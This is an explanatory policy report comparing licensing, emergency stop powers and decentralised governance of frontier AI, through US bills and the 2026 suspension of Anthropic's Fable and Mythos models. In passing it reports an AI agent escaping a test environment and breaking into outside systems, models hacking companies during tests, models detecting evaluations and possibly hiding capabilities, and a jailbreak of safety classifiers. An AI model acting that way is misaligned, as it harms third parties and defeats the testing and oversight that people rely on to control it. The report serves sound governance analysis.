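# Global licensing and shutdown powers over frontier AI compared with decentralised, iterative governance

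## What the dispute is about

People who want governments to control the most capable artificial intelligence disagree about how much power to put in one place. Some propose a single authority, ideally with worldwide reach, whose approval the most advanced systems would need in advance and which could shut them down in an emergency. Others favour polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies, such as regulators, courts, states and private auditors, stay formally independent and adjust to one another. They tend to combine this with iterative governance, where lawmakers start with modest rules and revise them as they get evidence from use, incidents and audits.

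Two legal powers are in dispute. A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it, so the activity remains unlawful if the authority delays or doesn't respond, unless the law provides otherwise. An emergency stop power lets an authority halt the training, release or operation of a model that is otherwise lawful. A government can hold either power without the other, and someone who supports emergency powers may well oppose licensing.

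### Frontier models and the firms that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. GPT-4 was the standard example when this debate began in 2023, but it stopped qualifying long ago.

Such a model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing between a network's neurons and so determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network on specialised chips, and software adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs improve.

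Release comes afterwards and takes several forms. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an app, which allows it to alter or withdraw the service at any time. It can also restrict access to a few vetted customers. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because the copies sit on machines that the developer does not control. The same is true of a model whose weights have been stolen. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, stresses that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them and pass them on at no cost.

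According to CSIS, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability to train frontier models, and the same ones (Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI) take part wherever governments consult on rules. The supply of chips is also concentrated. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) calls Nvidia the world's leading AI chipmaker, and the US Commerce Department decides which Chinese companies may buy its advanced chips. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. The US government therefore already runs a licensing system that affects frontier AI in another country, although it licenses hardware rather than models.

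This concentration makes a regulator's job easier, because there are few firms to inspect and large purchases of chips are hard to hide. Lawmakers usually define the frontier with a compute threshold, which is the number of training operations above which a rule applies. The European Union's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at ten times that, 10²⁶. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above California's threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds, counting only models for which it had a compute estimate.

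Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, doubted that the number of developers needing a licence would stay small. The cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, and they expected the cost of training language models to fall similarly. On that view, a licence for any fixed level of capability would work for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to train such a model for anyone to police them. The argument is weaker against a licence tied to the frontier itself, because the frontier rises as costs fall and the newest models still take resources that few firms have.

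### Who decides, when, and over what territory

Much of the argument runs together three choices that a lawmaker can make separately.

One disagreement is over whether a single body or several should make the decisions. Even a licensing system can involve several. The MONITOR Act, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in late 2026, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, point out that the bill relies on independent verification organisations for testing. These are private bodies that government recognises to audit developers or models.

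Another question is when a regulator should decide. A training licence is permission to build a model, and a deployment licence is permission to release or use it. A regulator can also wait and act only once something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that one of its agents (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems, including the AI software platform Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent ran partly on an internal prototype. A rule requiring approval before public release would not have applied to that test.

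Rules can also differ in territory, binding either one state or the whole world. Combining this choice with whether to require prior approval gives four possibilities.

| | Approval needed before release | No approval needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One state | A national licence, such as the MONITOR Act would create | A national law that makes developers publish their safety precautions |
| The world | A world agency that must approve every frontier model | A treaty under which each member state makes its developers report serious incidents |

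A US licence would control what companies may release in the United States, but a Chinese developer could still release the same kind of model in China. A national licence is therefore no substitute for a global regulator. The treaty in the last cell, by contrast, would apply to developers in every member state but would not require them to get permission.

A rule could have worldwide reach without a world body if states agreed on it and each enforced it at home. Asked about a world organisation at a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that it need not be one, provided that some set of standards or controls had global effect (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). The most centralised proposal is a master switch, meaning an emergency power that would let a single authority stop frontier AI worldwide.

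### Rules before the event and after it

Lawyers distinguish ex ante rules, which apply before an activity may begin, from ex post rules, which apply after harm or breach. Senator Lindsey Graham gave an example of an ex ante rule at the same hearing, saying that two friends cannot build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A speeding fine is an ex post rule because the driver needs no official approval for the journey, but the police can penalise the driver afterwards.

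Liability also works after the event, but the injured person brings the case. Graham gave the example of a ladder. If it fails, the buyer can sue the maker. The threat of damages gives the maker a reason to take care, without an official inspecting the ladder first. These methods are easy to combine, and Graham added that ladders also have to meet standards.

It is less clear how a frontier model should be classified. Howard compares it to a computer or to pen and paper, general-purpose tools whose makers are not held responsible for what other people do with them. He would regulate the use of AI in risky settings such as medicine and leave development alone. IBM's witness at the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery, took a similar position. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to place a general-purpose model under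 a law that sorts AI by its use. Howard would answer that this generality is why nobody can certify the model itself as safe. The incidents of 2026 count against his argument that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agent did its damage while the company was still testing it.

### From the 2023 hearing to the 2026 bills

The hearing on 16 May 2023 put licensing on the political agenda in Washington. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and standards with specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Gary Marcus, a professor and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.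 Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred to build on existing regulators, but she conceded under questioning that some tools might need a licence.

Altman told Hirono that the licence he proposed was for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do at that time. Within a week, on 22 May, OpenAI extended the idea beyond the United States by calling for an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems above a certain capability, require audits and restrict deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Brookings noted at the time that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also backed licensing.

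Opposition to licensing came quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan published their critique on 10 June. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licence requirement, that catching them would require surveillance of data centres and extraordinary government powers, and that the law would leave only a few companies with the best models. They also saw the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. Howard warned in July that a board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology could itself become the most powerful group in the world. More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which says that rushing towards the wrong regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition. Their aims included helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large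 AI systems, so they did not oppose all oversight.

Over the next two years legislators turned towards disclosure. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, which imposes duties on developers of the largest models but does not require them to hold a licence. California's legislature went further by passing SB 1047, a bill with a "kill switch" clause on fully shutting down dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. California and New York then enacted lighter laws in 2025 that require developers to publish their safety precautions. Altman's tone also changed. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 appearance with his May 2025 testimony, in which he asked senators for regulation that "does not slow us down".

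CSIS attributes the loss of the stricter clauses largely to industry opposition and worries that they were burdensome, and it describes what survived as a minimum common denominator. The record up to 2025 shows which rules could pass, so the turn to disclosure does not prove that disclosure is better at preventing harm.

New capabilities reopened the question in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. CSIS observes that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do so, and that another company might have chosen differently. The White House considered making developers prove their models safe before release, but settled in June for a voluntary review. Yet that same month it used export controls to cut off non-US citizens' access to Mythos and another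 Anthropic model, Fable. It lifted the controls some weeks later.

The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Members of Congress responded with bills on pre-release testing and on the ability to shut models down. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement saying that society might need the option to buy time, but more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the administration to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that restrictions would consolidate power among a few developers.

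In September the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relied mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a federal law should contain. Proposals ranged from incident reporting to a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. A September poll by AP and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI had developed too fast. This suggests that the public wants some restraint, but it is not evidence that people prefer licensing to other ways of imposing it.

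### The law in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Under a framework that the White House finalised by early August, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework had been kept confidential. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description is plausible because, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a senior official on the White House's AI task force has said that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Binding safety rules come mainly from the states. *United States*, by the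 lawyer Jonathan Tam, lists California's disclosure law, in force since January 2026, New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. In the EU, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and of smaller ones that the European AI Office designates, must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. No international body has the legal authority to license or stop a frontier model.

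## What a licence for a frontier model would require

Under a licensing law, a company may not release a frontier model until an authority approves it, whereas the usual alternative ways of checking a model leave the release decision with the company. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model called Heron and wants to start selling access to it on 1 March. If officials are still reviewing the file in June, the company still cannot legally release Heron.

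Voluntary testing demands the least. The company lets government specialists try Heron in February, hears their concerns, and can then release it whatever they found. Registration requires the company to tell an authority that Heron exists and who built it. Under a disclosure law, such as California's, the company must publish information about its safety precautions, but nobody has to approve what it publishes.

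In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company has kept to a standard or to its own promises. The companies that signed the September accord with President Trump have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such an auditor could find serious faults in Heron without making its release unlawful.

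Certification is a formal statement by a qualified body that Heron meets some standard. A company might seek a certificate just to reassure its customers, but if the law forbids release without one, the certifier is deciding whether to grant a licence. An audit can work the same way. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published a framework under which independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a model (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). If a failed audit stops the release, the auditor has the power of a licensing official, even if the statute doesn't call it licensing.

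### Licences for developers, training and deployment

A licence can cover a company, a training run or a release. A company would need a developer licence to work on frontier models at all, and Altman's 2023 proposal came close to this. The regulator reviews the company's security, staff and record, and a company that breaks the rules risks losing its whole AI business. But this review does not assess any particular model, such as Heron.

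The regulator issues a training licence before Heron exists. It can require the company to protect its computers well enough to stop thieves from copying the weights, and it can set conditions on how staff may use the model after training. But it can't test Heron, so it has to rely on a forecast of what Heron will be able to do. Such forecasts are hard to trust because, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unpredictably, and its developer may not notice them.

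A deployment licence gives the examiner a finished model to study, but the examination comes late. By then the company may have held the weights for months, a thief could already have copied them, and employees have probably used the model. The July intrusion at Hugging Face began at this stage, during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the test prompted OpenAI's models to attempt advanced hacking.

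Internal use matters more as companies use their models to build the next ones. The company could use Heron in-house to do much of the research for a successor without ever needing a deployment licence for Heron. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed this gap in an outline for legislation published on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors.

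A deployment licence can also go out of date. The company may retrain Heron or connect it to new tools, and users may find ways to make it more capable. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerged. A regulator has to decide how large a change requires a new application. The threshold needs to be low enough that the licence still describes the model in use, but high enough that examiners don't spend their time on routine updates.

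### The approval schemes of 2023 and 2024

Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in a 2023 paper. Its contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and think tanks, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They started from three problems: a developer may not know what its model can do, it cannot reliably prevent misuse once many people have access, and models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards.

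The paper argues that these problems create a need for safety standards, rules that let regulators see what developers are doing, and some way to make developers comply. It raises licensing only as one way to secure compliance. Another is a supervisory authority with the power to identify and punish violations. The paper considers a licence for deployment and "potentially" one for development, and it warns against both overregulation and moving too slowly.

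The three problems make a good case for binding rules, but they do not show that a licence should be one of them. A supervisor that can enter a laboratory, read its test results and impose heavy fines also deals with hidden capabilities and careless release. A licence is preferable only if penalties would come too late or fail to deter. The third problem gives some reason to think they would come too late, because a fine cannot undo the spread of a model.

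The paper proposes graded approval. Depending on the assessed risk, a developer might release a model without restriction, release it with safeguards such as further training to refuse dangerous instructions, or withhold it entirely. The paper also acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a statute, and suggests using a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify models that might qualify.

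*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the general idea into a procedure, drawing on type certification, the process the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve a type of aircraft. Heron would enter the process before it was trained, because the company planned to use more computation than the threshold allowed without approval.

1. The company applies for training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will develop during training, and verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Training may not start until the regulator agrees.
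2. The regulator monitors the training run. Meanwhile it writes a "certification basis", which is a list of everything Heron must satisfy before the company may lawfully deploy it. For each item the company plans experiments. If one item were that Heron must not help criminals break into computer systems, the company might plan to pay professional hackers to try to get such help.
3. After training, the experiments take place, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
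4. If Heron satisfies every item, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for lawful deployment, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

The scheme combines a training licence with a deployment licence. While training is still under way, the company learns what it will have to prove, which should shorten the wait at the end. The regulator starts monitoring before the training run begins, so it can address theft and internal use as well as release. It can also hold the company to a list of requirements instead of relying on a general impression of whether Heron seems safe.

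In support, *Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA's examiners know a great deal about how aircraft fail, and an aircraft has one main function. The report acknowledges that frontier models are different. Its main challenges include writing a list specific and comprehensive enough to guarantee that a model is ready, and creating reliable experiments for each item. Those are steps 2 and 3, and if they fail, the deployment card means very little. Companies might also deploy models without permission, for instance internally, and a compute threshold might cover harmless models. The report recommends that agencies, companies and researchers start improving their evaluation techniques well before any such law takes effect.

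### What the bills in Congress would require

Four proposals in Congress would require an examiner to review a finished model before its public release, though only some amount to licensing. The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September of that year. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft.

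| Proposal | Models covered | Examiner | What makes release lawful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | The developer takes part in the testing programme and hands over what the department requests |
| American AI Security Act | Powerful models, when new or substantially modified | National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer carries out the agency's recommendations, or the agency misses its deadline |
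| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The government approves the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, including those for internal use | Government evaluators inside the company | The model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |

By the definitions above, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create compulsory testing rather than a licence. A developer could not deploy a model unless it had joined the testing programme and supplied the code, training data, weights or other material that the department asked for, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would then test the model and write a formal report on its risks. The bill's text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet, so Heron could go on sale the day after a damning report. Press coverage made the bill sound like a licence.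 Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), for example, wrongly said that a developer could not sell a system until it met the bill's safety criteria.

The bill gives the department no deadline for finishing a test, but a slow test would not clearly block a release, because the bill sets no pass mark and the ban depends on what the developer has done. However, the bill does not define "participate", so the department could argue that a developer whose test is unfinished has not yet participated. The bill has no appeal procedure for settling such a dispute, and the fine would grow each day.

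The bill's definition of deployment covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban does not apply to internal use. But the duty to cooperate begins much earlier, because a company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could therefore request plans and security details for Heron before training, but the bill would not let it forbid the run.

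The American AI Security Act comes closer to a licence. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally deploy the model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations. CBS News's *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* reports Gottheimer's view that the government should be the one to test a new model and say either that it is fine or that the company must make changes.

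The review would last 30 days, and the agency could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the company submitted Heron on 1 January, it would have an answer by early March or could release the model without one. This is a form of deemed approval, in which an application counts as approved if the authority misses its deadline. It protects developers against a regulator that never answers, but a busy agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

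As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the MONITOR Act is a licensing bill in the full sense. Under a licensing law without deemed approval, an overloaded examiner keeps safe models off the market along with dangerous ones, which is the opposite of what delay does under Gottheimer's bill. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that in October Schiff based his case for federal oversight on the profit motive and a collective action problem, in which a company that takes time over safety falls behind rivals that do not. This is a good objection to voluntary commitments, but it doesn't favour licensing over compulsory audits, which would also bind every competitor.

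The SAFE AI Act draft has the widest reach. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment, so it would cover internal use, which a licence for public release misses. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills, mainly because the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight of their development. In their reading, CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, and by then newer models would probably have replaced today's at the frontier.

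A developer needs some way to contest a licensing decision. The *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, promises due process alongside strong government oversight. For a licence, the speed of an appeal matters as much as the right to one, because a company that wins in court after nine months has lost most of the time in which its model was worth selling.

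### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

The arrangement in force formally requires little compared with these bills. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for the voluntary 30-day review of models before release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a model qualifies if it reaches certain levels of cyber capability, but the thresholds are classified. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing or distributing AI models. If the company declined to submit Heron, the order itself would not make the release unlawful.

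Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which fits Conner's description of a de facto licensing system. A company that expects export controls if it refuses to cooperate may treat a voluntary review as compulsory. A statute could be an improvement for such a company, because Congress could publish the criteria, set a deadline and provide for appeals. A developer cannot count on any of these under an informal understanding with officials.

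### Whether an examiner can establish that a model is safe

All these schemes depend on someone being able to examine a model and judge it soundly, which requires people, among other things. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, commented on an OpenAI blueprint for regulation that also included a check before release. It concluded that the check would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

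Legislators disagree about where to find these examiners. The MONITOR Act relies on private organisations. Gottheimer doubts that they can replace the government, and MeriTalk reports him as saying that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a private testing industry would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent. A licensing agency could receive many times more applications than there are laboratories, because each laboratory releases several models and keeps changing them, particularly if the law requires a fresh review after every substantial modification.

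Even with more staff, examiners couldn't test everything that people might ask Heron to do, because frontier models are so general. Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If Heron plans a working cyberattack, the examiner knows it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the examiner may have given it poor instructions and a more skilful user may succeed next month.

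An examiner can instead test for specific dangers. The NSA review in the American AI Security Act would check whether Heron could help with cyberattacks and certain weapons, without trying to certify it as safe in general. Specialists can design demanding tests for a short list of dangers and improve them with experience. But approval covers only the dangers on the list, so a model could pass the NSA's review and still deceive its users or resist being switched off.

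Behavioural tests are also less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. An examiner uses the model's behaviour in a test to predict its behaviour in use, but a model that detects the test might behave differently in the two settings. Some frontier models have generated text during evaluations expressing suspicion that they were being tested. This does not prove that they would have behaved worse without the suspicion, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

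The Hawley-Blumenthal bill addresses this risk by defining "scheming behavior" to include a system's hiding its true capabilities, and by calling for blind evaluations and for attacks by testers as skilled as sophisticated criminals. Another remedy is to watch the model doing real work. The evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies might do this, as might the outside evaluators with "employee-like access" in Amodei's outline. A model should find months of observation harder to recognise as a test than a set of artificial tasks. But such observation takes much longer than 30 days, so a deadline short enough to satisfy developers may rule out the better evidence.

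Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because their behaviour becomes harder to explain. Her organisation supports compulsory audits, but auditors would have the same difficulty. Poor tests are a problem for every system of oversight, but they do more harm under licensing, because a company can present official approval as proof of safety, and a mistaken refusal keeps a useful model from everyone.

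### Who should carry the burden of proof

Supporters of licensing can accept these limits and still want a licence. They would argue that if nobody can tell whether Heron is safe, the company that wants to sell it should bear the consequences of that doubt. Maloy made a modest version of this argument in the statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, saying that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

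There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company. It knows far more about Heron than any official does, and *Certified Safe* lists narrowing this gap as an advantage of approval. The company will also receive the profits. A developer that must produce evidence before it can earn money has a reason to pay for better tests, whereas if the government has to prove danger, the developer may gain by not looking closely for it. In a coalition letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories argue that the summer's incidents and the companies' incomplete accounts of them show that developers cannot be trusted to set their own rules.

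Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that puts the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

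The two approaches lead to different outcomes when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose examiners suspect Heron could cripple a power grid, but half of their tests contradict the other half. A licensing system would keep Heron off the market until the company resolved the doubt, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the company sell it unless a judge was persuaded of the danger. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on the scale specified in the draft. The draft's test concerns foreseeable risk, so a court could act before a disaster, but officials would have to argue that the model risks a kind of harm that has no precedent.

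Putting the burden of proof on developers does not settle how much they must prove. No company can show that Heron will never do harm, so a regulator that required such proof would in effect ban the model. *Certified Safe* avoids this by requiring developers to meet a finite list of requirements instead. A company can prove that it meets them, but they protect the public only against dangers that the regulator thought to include and knows how to test for.

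Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the government would gather that knowledge before deciding whether to require a licence. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to send Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight, based on its test results, and update it every year. MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from superintelligence, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the recommendation could include licensing, and welcomes the pressure this would put on Congress to act. Until Congress acted, a developer could still lawfully release a model that had done badly in the department's tests.

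## Emergency powers to stop a model

Under an emergency stop power, a developer can train and release a model until the government intervenes. It does not have to wait for a decision first, as it would under a licensing law. If the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from the last section, starts selling access on 1 March and officials do nothing, Heron stays on sale.

The power may cover several acts, some much more disruptive than others. Blocking a release delays a product that nobody depends on yet. Withdrawing a model in use is more disruptive because customers may have built it into their work, and the order can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An official might also halt a training run. The company can save the unfinished model and resume later, so a mistaken order does limited damage, but the official has to rely on a forecast,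 as with a training licence.

In the fourth act, which comes before any emergency, the government orders the developer to keep a working shutdown mechanism so that it can obey a later order. This is harder when several companies host the same model, because a shutdown has to cover all of them. For example, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), customers can reach its model Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own.

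A stop power can still work like a licence. If officials can withdraw any model at any time and have never published their criteria, a careful company will seek their approval and wait for it before releasing a model, even though no statute requires this.

### What a stop law has to settle

The most important choice for legislators is whether officials can stop a model only after it has done harm or as soon as they foresee harm. Officials who wait will have clearer facts, but a cyberattack can spread within hours, so a stop order may come too late to be of much use. Officials who act on a forecast can prevent more harm, but they will also stop some models that would have done no harm.

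The law also has to specify how strong the evidence must be and whether the developer can see it. Officials may have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a source or keeping a working attack from spreading. But a developer that doesn't know what the fault is can't fix it or show that the officials are mistaken.

The order to stop a model could come from an agency, a cabinet secretary or a judge. An agency with its own testers understands the models best. A cabinet secretary can act quickly but may have political reasons to favour or punish a company. A judge has fewer such reasons but knows less about AI and needs time to hear both sides.

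How fast officials may order a model stopped should depend on how long the order lasts. It's reasonable to let them act within an hour on thin evidence if the order expires after two weeks unless a court renews it. An order with no end date needs better evidence at the outset, because the company keeps losing customers until the review ends. The law should also set criteria for lifting an order. Without them, the company can't tell what to repair, and a court has little to check the decision against.

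In June 2026 the US government stopped two models under an export law that answered almost none of these questions for AI.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The company was in court with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, and its list of organisations with access to Mythos had alarmed security officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

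On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. A technique for getting round such safeguards is called a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

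Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all laboratories' frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

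Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Its central order, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic "until further notice" to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any foreign person anywhere.

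The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company could comply only by shutting everyone out. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, at a time when the company needed engineers to repair the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the models off the market for everyone and knew that the order would have that effect. This is plausible, since officials had spent the day asking Anthropic to withdraw the models.

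The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m. and the first refusal at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter.

### The export-control theory

American export law covers technology and software as well as physical goods, and two of its features made it attractive for this purpose. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

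Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

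The weakest part of the theory is the claim that someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

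Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that giving access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because rivals can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. In distillation, they put huge numbers of questions to the model and train their own on the answers. But the essay points out that export rules don't treat the release of compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why distillation should make access a release of the technology if the possibility of recovering source code isn't enough to do so for compiled software.

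Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. That would justify controlling such answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block them.

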